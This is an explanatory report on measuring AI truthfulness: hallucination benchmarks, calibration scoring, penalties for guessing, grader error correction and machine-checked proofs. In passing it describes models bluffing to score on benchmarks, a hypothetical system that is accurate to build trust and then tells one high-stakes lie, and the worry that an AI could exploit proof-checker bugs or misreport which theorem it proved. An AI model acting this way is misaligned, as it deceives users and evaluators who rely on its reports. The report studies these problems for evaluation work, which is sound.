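FACTS Grounding, part of the FACTS Leaderboard, deliberately tests only whether a model's answer is supported by a given document. It gives the model the document and a request, with instructions to answer from that document alone. Judge models reject answers that do not properly address the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining answers.

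If the document is a leaflet that wrongly lists grapefruit juice as safe with imatinib, an assistant that repeated the error would pass the test. It would fail if it added a correct warning from its own knowledge. This is the right test for a tool that summarises contracts or patient records, because users need to know what the document contains. To test truthfulness, someone must also establish that the document is accurate and up to date, which may mean tracing its claims to their origin.

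The opposite mistake is to treat every unsupported claim as false. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues combined refuted claims with claims that lacked enough evidence, and Magomere and colleagues used only the labels "supported" and "not supported". This makes methods easier to compare, but it lowers the score of an assistant that makes true statements about obscure subjects. A regulator would want separate counts of refuted and unsupported claims, because a failed search is only weak evidence that a statement is false. The regulator might still object to an unsupported claim that the assistant stated with great confidence.

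### HalluHard and the checking of citations

Most of these benchmarks use single questions, while people often ask an assistant several in a row. HalluHard tests models in conversations on subjects where errors can have serious consequences. Fan and colleagues compiled 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines and 200 on computer programming. One medical question is about protein kinase inhibitors, a family of cancer drugs. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

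The judging software extracts claims and their citations from each answer and samples up to five claims. It then searches for each cited source and, where necessary, reads the full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist, does not match the citation, or does not support what the assistant attributed to it. In one claim the software caught, the assistant cited the correct paper for SimpleQA but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

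For law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims checked. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so there the rate is the share of whole answers that contain at least one invented software package, function or similar error. These were the rates in February 2026, in per cent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search:

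| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning mode) | GPT-5.2 (reasoning mode) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Newer versions of both models have since come out. Within each family of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the more capable ones generally had lower rates, so the newest models would probably do better. The averages are also less useful than the rates for each subject because they mix two units, claims and whole answers.

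Search helped most in research and medicine. On research questions, it cut the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. But the cited source still did not support 29.5% of the claims, down from 83.9%. For GPT-5.2 with search, that figure was still 51.6%. Fan and colleagues suggest that these failures persist partly because the models could not open PDFs directly from search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs.

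In the three subjects with citations, rates tended to rise as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later, apparently because the model was building on its own mistakes. In programming, rates tended to fall because the follow-up questions were usually narrower. A certifier who tested only opening questions could therefore underestimate the errors in a long medical conversation.

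Without search, Claude had to recall both a fact and a source for it, and a true claim with the wrong source counted as a hallucination. A rate of 60% therefore does not mean that 60% of its claims were false. The rate is closer to how often a reader who checked a citation would fail to find the claim there. It also depends heavily on the choice of questions. On LongFact, whose subjects are well documented online, GPT-5 models had reached rates of around 1% without search.

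In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues sample a fixed number of claims, which stops long answers from dominating the results. They also intended this to stop a model from improving its hallucination rate by writing less, but an assistant that made only a few safe claims per answer would still get a low rate because HalluHard doesn't measure coverage.

Automated checking is already cheap. Two postgraduate students took around ten hours to check just over 120 claims from ten answers. Fan and colleagues' software checked the same answers for about $0.11 in searches, plus the cost of running OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the judge. The total was about a third of the cost of having an OpenAI model search the web and judge the claims by itself. The software's verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched the students' agreed verdicts 88% of the time, compared with 82% for SAFE. At these rates, the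 searches for 10,000 answers would cost about $110, and checking them by hand would take roughly 10,000 hours. Splitting the answers into three times as many claims would roughly triple the software's cost.

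## How can we measure whether an AI knows when it might be wrong?

Claim checking shows how often an assistant is wrong, but the patient on imatinib can't use it to work out which answers to doubt. If the assistant had said it was only 40% sure that grapefruit juice was fine, the patient might have asked a pharmacist. That figure is useful only if the system is calibrated, meaning that statements given 40% confidence are true about 40% of the time, and likewise at every other level.

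Evans and colleagues wanted evaluators to test calibration even in systems that avoid negligent falsehoods, because a probability estimate counts as negligent only if it is clearly wrong. An assistant that gives a probability of 90% when it should give 75% might never state a negligent falsehood, yet it would mislead people thousands of times.

### Scoring confidence

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts *N* answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right. If bin *b* holds *n_b* answers:

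- ECE = the sum over all bins of (*n_b* / *N*) × |accuracy in *b* − average confidence in *b*|

The Brier score, published in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It compares each confidence *p*, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

- Brier score = the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all answers

Zero is the best possible score on both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Evans and colleagues describe a system that gives 90% confidence to nine plain truths and one plain falsehood. Its ECE is 0 because all ten statements fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 90%. Its Brier score is 0.09, because each true statement adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total and the false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, and the total is divided by ten. A listener who trusts the system would be slightly too doubtful about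 the nine truths and badly misled about the falsehood.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. If an answer has probability *q* of being right and the system states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and so best, when *p* = *q*.

ECE lacks this property. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a system can push its ECE towards zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a system gets ten out of ten answers right at 85% confidence and eight out of ten right at 95%. If all twenty answers go in one bin, confidence and accuracy both average 90% and the ECE is 0. If the two groups go in separate bins, confidence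 and accuracy differ by 15 percentage points in each, and the ECE is 0.15.

Besides being calibrated, an AI's confidence scores must separate right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows variations of the ten-statement example, using bins 10 points wide.

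| Confidence in the nine truths | Confidence in the falsehood | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

A patient would want the system in the middle row, although its ECE is worse than the top system's. The bottom system has a perfect AUROC because its confidence in the falsehood (99%) is lower than its confidence in the truth (100%), but it still presents the falsehood as almost certain. Only the Brier score ranks the middle system first.

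Brier scores are hard to compare across tests because they also depend on how difficult the questions are. If a system answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and always states *a* as its confidence, its score is *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.09 in the top row. A score below this baseline shows that the system states higher confidence, on average, in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

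All these scores need a number for each answer, and an evaluator can get one in several ways:

| Source of confidence | What an outside evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access that many companies do not give |
| A stated percentage | Only the ability to ask for one |
| Wording such as "probably" | A rule for turning words into numbers |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Several answers to each question and a way to compare their meanings |
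| Abstention | Answers to many questions, ideally at several stated penalties for errors |

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. After pre-training, models tend to be fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions by this measure, but fine-tuning often makes their calibration worse, as OpenAI reported for GPT-4. In free text, the probability of an idea is also spread over the many ways to word it.

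Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in its best-known form in 2024, deals with the wording problem. An evaluator asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates −Σ *p_k* ln *p_k*, where *p_k* is the share of answers with meaning *k*. If all the answers agree, the result is 0. When Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Three different answers give an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.1, a strong sign that the model was making them up. (His birthday is in the autumn.)

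Repeated sampling can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) used 99 trivia questions to compare agreement between repeated answers with the percentage confidence that models stated alongside their answers. All three extra samples repeated the error in four of the nine questions that DeepSeek Flash got wrong, and in two of the eight that Claude Sonnet 5 got wrong. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement did, with an AUROC of 0.96 versus 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.94 versus 0.79 for Claude. The Brier score for stated confidence, where lower is better, was 0.042 for DeepSeek, about half its baseline, and 0.049 for Claude, about a third below its baseline.

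With so few errors, these figures are imprecise, and stated confidence also depends on how the evaluator asks for it. When Meyer and colleagues had the models rate the same answers again using equivalent questions, 4% to 9% of the ratings moved across an 80% threshold. Faulty reference answers can also make a model look overconfident, because its correct answers are marked wrong. One reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly answered eight.

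Most people never ask an AI assistant for a percentage, so they judge its confidence by wording such as "probably" and by whether it answers at all. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and poorly calibrated on another. An evaluation that reports calibration therefore needs to specify which signal it measured.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

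Abstention is the simplest of these signals, but most tests discourage it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who bluff in exams. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even guessing a birthday at random scores higher on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

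Developers use accuracy scores to choose between models and training methods, so the scores affect which models people end up using. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues think that adding a few hallucination tests would change little as long as the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

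The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something, as in the penalty score suggested for SimpleQA. If the penalty is *L* points, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which beats the zero for abstaining only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). For answering to pay only above a confidence of *t*, the evaluator sets *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), which rearranges to:

- *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

A one-point penalty for wrong answers, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of three points, and 90% needs nine. Giving *t* points for an abstention, where *t* is the threshold, and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

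Some exams for humans have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, and doing so in the mainstream benchmarks. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher can depend on the penalty chosen, so developers have no agreed target. When the penalty is stated, one model can do best at every penalty by changing how often it abstains. They call this behavioural calibration, and an outsider can check it by comparing how often the model is right and wrong at several penalties.

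In the 2026 version of their work, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the method looked harmful because it cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. With a stated penalty of one point, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also helped the other three models.

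The models responded to the stated penalty, but not enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the double-answer method, so each would have done better by never answering. At three points, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, although it was told to answer only when it was more than 75% sure.

### Objections to penalising guesses

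Wei Xing objected in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that people used to confident answers would soon abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. This is a reasonable worry if the chatbot applies one high confidence threshold to every question. But an explicit threshold can be low for casual questions and high for drug advice, and a chatbot can give a tentative answer instead of none. The commercial pressure is also a reason to put the threshold in a standard, because a cautious company would then be less likely to lose customers to a rival whose chatbot presents guesses as facts.

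Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model might abstain when it should if a test announces the penalty for wrong answers, but still guess when a patient asks about grapefruit. A certifier could choose a penalty for each domain and test the model with and without the announcement. *I-CALM* (2026) instead puts the payoffs into the prompts of a model already in use, which requires no access to its internals.

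A harder problem is that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" leave out much of what people say. "I would guess it's safe, but check with your pharmacist" is neither a plain answer nor an abstention. The labels also treat all errors alike, even though a wrong dose is worse than a wrong date. Kalai and colleagues accept both limitations and defend the scheme as a practical improvement on tests that give no credit for expressing doubt.

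### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence accurately. A common reward is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score, which is the squared gap between confidence and outcome. A right answer at confidence *p* earns 2*p* − *p*², and a wrong one earns −*p*². This reward is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' test. If the evaluator gave *t* points for abstaining and picked *t* at random between 0 and 1, a model that answered whenever *p* exceeded *t* would on average earn half this reward plus half a point.

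*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used this reward to train a model on factual questions. The model's accuracy hardly changed (34.5% to 35.8%), but its ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. The share of its wrong answers for which it stated more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

A model with 35.8% accuracy could get an ECE near zero by always saying "36%", but its Brier score would be 0.23. The trained model's score is about 28% lower, so its stated confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The original score of 0.504 was about twice the 0.25 that a model would get by always saying "50%".

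Training does not always achieve this. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied three small reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On mathematics questions, the models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses, and the confidence they stated for wrong answers was also mostly high. Training one of them, Qwen3-8B, with the same reward lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC. When the trained model moved from an easier set of problems to a harder one, its success rate fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

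Wang and colleagues trace this to how reinforcement learning adjusts a model, which is by rewarding or penalising the responses it produces. A model that almost never says "20%" therefore gets almost no chance to learn when it should. They address this by first teaching the model to use a wide range of confidence values. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses at each target. On 16 benchmarks, adding this first step improved calibration and AUROC for all five training methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

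Good calibration on single steps does not establish good calibration on a whole task, because the chance of completing every step also depends on how often errors occur together. Suppose an AI agent must complete two steps and its 90% confidence in each is accurate. It will succeed at both 81% of the time if the errors are independent, 90% if they always occur together and 80% if they never do. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

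### Answering only above a threshold

Confidence is most useful when something depends on it. A pharmacy could let its assistant answer when its confidence is above a threshold and pass every other question to a pharmacist. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, describes how to attach a statistical guarantee to such a rule:

1. The model answers 200 questions with known answers and states its confidence in each.
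2. For each possible threshold, the evaluator counts the answers above it and the errors among them.
3. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, turns these counts into an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with 95% confidence.
4. The evaluator picks the lowest threshold whose limit is within the allowed risk. If there is none, the model must pass on every question.

For example, ten errors in 100 answers give an upper limit of about 16%, which meets a 20% cap but not a 10% one. The method makes the limit somewhat stricter to allow for trying many thresholds.

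Shen tested 11 small open-weight models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, school science and TruthfulQA. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set qualified at a 20% risk, and none did at 10%. Qwen2.5-14B qualified on science while answering 99.8% of the questions, mainly because it was already right 92% of the time. Confidence made more difference on TruthfulQA, where the same model was right on 78.5% of all the questions but on about 86% of the 43.6% it answered itself rather than handing off.

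The other models failed largely because their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 across the 22 combinations. Shen corrected the confidence scores afterwards with a formula that maps stated confidence to observed accuracy, which cut Gemma3-1B's ECE on science questions from 0.687 to 0.030. But the correction doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't help anyone choose which ones to trust. Gemma3-1B was right about a quarter of the time, and its corrected confidence matched that rate on average but was no use for judging any particular answer.

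These models are far weaker than the leading ones in late 2026, and the results on trivia suggest that stronger models separate right answers from wrong ones much better. Even for a stronger model, the guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the 200 in the test, and thresholds set on science questions did not carry over to TruthfulQA. A pharmacy would need to draw its test questions from those its own customers ask, and repeat the test when the questions or the model changed.

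### What a calibration clause could require

Few developers publish anything that a calibration clause could build on. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in recent reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Measuring calibration on short questions would take little extra work, because the benchmarks already record which answers are right. Long answers are harder because each claim needs its own confidence estimate and has to be judged separately, and there may be no agreement on whether a contested claim is true.

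A clause for a medical assistant might read as follows, with illustrative figures. On a hidden set of questions drawn from real use, the assistant must state its confidence as a percentage with every answer, in the form its users see. Its Brier score must be at least 30% below the baseline *a*(1 − *a*). No more than 5% of answers given at 95% confidence or above may be wrong. The assistant must answer at least 70% of the questions, and at least 90% of those answers must be right.

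Each part of the clause blocks a way to comply without showing that the system knows when it might be wrong. If the clause only capped ECE, an assistant could pass by stating 90% confidence in every answer, as long as it was right 90% of the time. The clause needs a minimum accuracy because a system could get a perfect Brier score by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence. It also needs a minimum share of questions answered, because an assistant could otherwise answer only the easiest ones. A developer allowed to choose the questions could mix trivial ones with impossible ones, which would make any system look good at telling the two apart.

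The clause would also have to specify one wording for the request for a percentage, or use several, because so many ratings changed in Meyer and colleagues' test. If the product does not normally show percentages, the certifier should score the phrases it does show, because an assistant could give the certifier careful figures and still tell every patient that grapefruit juice is "fine".

No clause of this kind would catch a single well-chosen falsehood. In a test of 10,000 statements, one false statement made with complete certainty adds only 0.0001 to the Brier score. Evans and colleagues compare a system that does this to a person who is scrupulously accurate to win trust and then tells one high-stakes lie. A standard would therefore have to count a confident falsehood about a cancer drug as a violation, whatever the system's average score.

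## How far can the graders be trusted?

Every score described so far depends on judging which answers are right. Usually a model does this by comparing the system's answer with a reference answer that a person wrote. Either the person or the model may make mistakes. These mistakes matter little when a benchmark ranks two systems that score 40% and 60%. But if a truthfulness standard caps false claims at 1%, the grader may well make more mistakes than the system.

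### Mistakes in the reference answers

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues investigated why leading models scored poorly on six physics benchmarks even though physicists found them very capable. Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed answers that the original graders had marked wrong and decided whether the model had made a mistake, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the question or its reference answer was faulty. On the three benchmarks based on existing exercises and exams, the model was at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. One grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6*P*/18, the same quantity written differently.

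OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had a published score of 32% on CritPt, a set of 70 research-level problems. The reviewers worked out their own answers to 56 of the problems, and the model scored 83% against those answers on the original wording of the questions. The choice of problems can't explain much of the gap, because even if the model had failed all 14 of the others, its published score on those 56 would have been only 40%.

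Corrections like these mostly push scores up. On four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so they could not find wrong answers that a grader had accepted. On the physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47% to 79%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The model had about 95 right answers before the correction and 91 after it, so the rise came from dropping questions it had missed. Those questions may well have been faulty, but a certifier should also ask experts to review a sample of the answers marked right.

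Experts also make mistakes on problems they wrote themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. Nearly every answer is a number, so that no model has to judge whether two formulas are equivalent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several problems wrong. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answer was right in each case, bringing its final score to 49 out of 50. The experts had rechecked because Astra disagreed with them, so an error that Astra shared would probably have stayed in the answer key.

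Human labels in hallucination tests have similar problems. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 1,835 news summaries that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the original article. In 283 cases the two models and the human label did not all agree, and two people judged 141 of these again. Where both models had contradicted the label, the new verdict matched the models' judgment in 70 of 84 cases.

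That probably overstates how often the labels were wrong. The two people had co-written the study, and they saw each model's reasons and the passage it objected to, but saw no reasons for the original label. If they still disagreed after discussing a case, a majority vote settled it, and the models had two of the five votes. A certifier correcting labels this way could hide which verdict came from a model, and give reasons for both verdicts or neither.

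### How closely models match expert graders

Some questions have no reference answer, so a model grading the responses has to imitate expert judgment. *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test of how chatbots handle the news, which Forum AI published ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections. A politically mixed group of former officials, economists, journalists and others defined what a good answer looks like. Forum AI then adjusted its model judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time, and used them to grade 12,542 answers from four chatbots. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

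An agreement rate of 86% leaves a lot of room for error. If it holds for factual accuracy alone and for each chatbot, and the experts are always right, then the judges are wrong about 14% of the answers. The true share of answers with an error could be anywhere from 16%, if all those mistakes were false alarms, to 44%, if they were all missed errors. ChatGPT would still beat Claude, because its true error rate could be at most 23% and Claude's at least 27%. But Gemini's could be anywhere from 11% to 39%, so its rank is uncertain. To use such judges, a regulator would need to know separately how often they raise false alarms and how often they miss errors.

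Models do worse when they rate claims without expert help. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a study, led by Matthew DeVerna, in which 15 models rated more than 6,000 political claims. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated these claims on its six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Working from memory, the models had a macro-F1 (the average F-score over the six ratings) of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Random guessing among six equally common ratings would score about 0.17. Step-by-step reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models somewhat, but Google's had trouble finding useful pages.

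Scores rose sharply when the researchers gave each model the most relevant summaries from a curated database, and the best model went from 0.27 to 0.90. But the summaries were of PolitiFact's own articles explaining its ratings, so the models had in effect been given the official reasoning. The study is good evidence that a model can apply a verdict experts have already reached, which is most of what a certifier needs for well-known drug interactions, but much weaker evidence that a model could grade a claim nobody has checked before. The low scores without the database also exaggerate the problem a little, because the six-point scale makes "Half True" a wrong answer for a claim PolitiFact rated "Mostly True".

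### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 claims and 1% of them are false. The grader catches 90% of false claims but also flags 2% of true ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| True claims | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The measured rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. This assistant would fail a standard that allowed at most 2% false claims. An assistant that never said anything false would have a measured rate of about 2%, so it would have roughly an even chance of failing too.

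If we know how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, we can work backwards. Let *r* be the true share of false claims, *s* the share of false claims that the grader catches, and *f* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags:

- Measured rate = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)
- *r* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *r* = (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders and shows that the uncorrected score can be wrong in either direction. With the grader in the table, the measured rate is too high if fewer than one claim in six is false, and too low if more are.

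The correction is only as accurate as the figures for *s* and *f*. When falsehoods are rare, *f* matters most. If the certifier believes that *f* is 2% but it is really 3%, the corrected rate for the same assistant is 2.1%. If *f* is really 1% and the certifier still believes it is 2%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero, which is impossible.

To estimate *f*, people have to check a sample of claims and count how many of the true ones the grader flags. Ten flags in 500 true claims would be consistent with a value of *f* from about 1% to 3.6%. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, people would have to check about 3,800 true claims to estimate the corrected rate to within half a percentage point, even if the grader could mark unlimited answers. In one of their examples, about 200 checked answers give an interval ten percentage points wide, which is narrow enough to tell a mediocre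 system from a good one but too wide to enforce a 1% cap.

A certifier could have people review all 288 flagged claims, which would confirm 90 falsehoods, and then check 1,000 of the claims that the grader passed. If that check found one more falsehood, the true rate among the 10,000 claims would very probably lie between 0.9% and 1.4%. This method takes about 1,300 human checks instead of 3,800, and it doesn't depend on how the grader performed in an earlier test.

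### When the grader is biased

The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate for every system it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the error can be when this assumption is false. On a set of biology questions, the small model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another small model, Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval far from zero.

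This happened because *s* − *f*, which measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The formula divides by this number, so a small value greatly magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

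Another method, PPI++, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. It starts with the result from a sample of the model's own answers that people have checked, then adjusts it using the difference between the judge's scores on all the answers and on that sample. When the judge is poor, the method gives the adjustment little weight and relies mostly on the human checks.

A grader may also favour models from its own developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) traces much of this to shared mistakes, which are more likely between models from the same developer. For example, a grader that wrongly treats grapefruit juice as safe with imatinib would pass every assistant that made the same error. Some of the apparent favouritism is probably just poor grading. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that only 51% of earlier examples of models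 preferring their own answers remained statistically significant after allowing for the quality of the grader.

The effect on a standard is the same whatever the cause. Suppose the grader in the table catches only 60% of the false claims made by a model from its own family. If 3% of that model's claims are false, the usual correction puts the rate at 2.0%. A rival with a true rate of 2.5% would get a corrected rate of 2.5% and look worse, although it is more truthful.

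Using a panel of graders from several developers helps less than one might expect, because the graders often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine model judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts can therefore be wrong far more often than the panel's size suggests, so people should check some of them too.

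### Machine-checked proof

All these repairs rely on people to settle the hard cases. That can fail, as with Astra's physics answers, where the experts noticed their own errors only after the model disagreed with them. Once a system knows more than anyone available to check it, a certifier needs another way to tell whether a claim is true.

Mathematics has the best grader. Proofs can be written in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines long, far more than any referee could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, after dozens of people had compiled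 it and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

Checkers can have bugs too. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and similar programs during 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try this without being asked, but he responded to the worry by building a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof. The communities used it on Alpöge's proof.

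No checker can confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so people have to read it and judge. In this case the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it carefully. The communities copied it into a separate file and used two programs to confirm that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.

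Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains how a theorem can be misstated in Lean. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A plausible Lean version that uses natural numbers is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake would at least be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A misstatement that is trivially true is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that a certain kind of function has a highest point. If the writer swaps two phrases, the statement becomes "for every point, there is a point at least as high", which is always true because every point is at least as high as itself. Lean accepts both versions as well-formed, and a careless reader might take the easy proof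 of the second as a proof of the first.

An AI's formal proof may also cover less than the paper that comes with it. According to a Xena post, OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and the code for about 38 of them did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Other statements are very long. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions.

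Most claims that a truthfulness standard covers have no formal version. Lean could check the arithmetic in a drug dose, but it takes experiments to find out whether grapefruit juice raises the level of imatinib in the blood. Even in mathematics, a system could prove one theorem and then tell the user it had proved a different one.

### Claims that events settle

People can check a prediction with a clear outcome without knowing more than the forecaster, just as anyone can see whether it rained. Forecasting contests can therefore test systems that are better informed than the contests' organizers. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before.

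*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 their lead had been about 20 points. Human forecasters could soon be little help in judging the best AI forecasts in advance, but those forecasts can still be scored once the outcomes are known.

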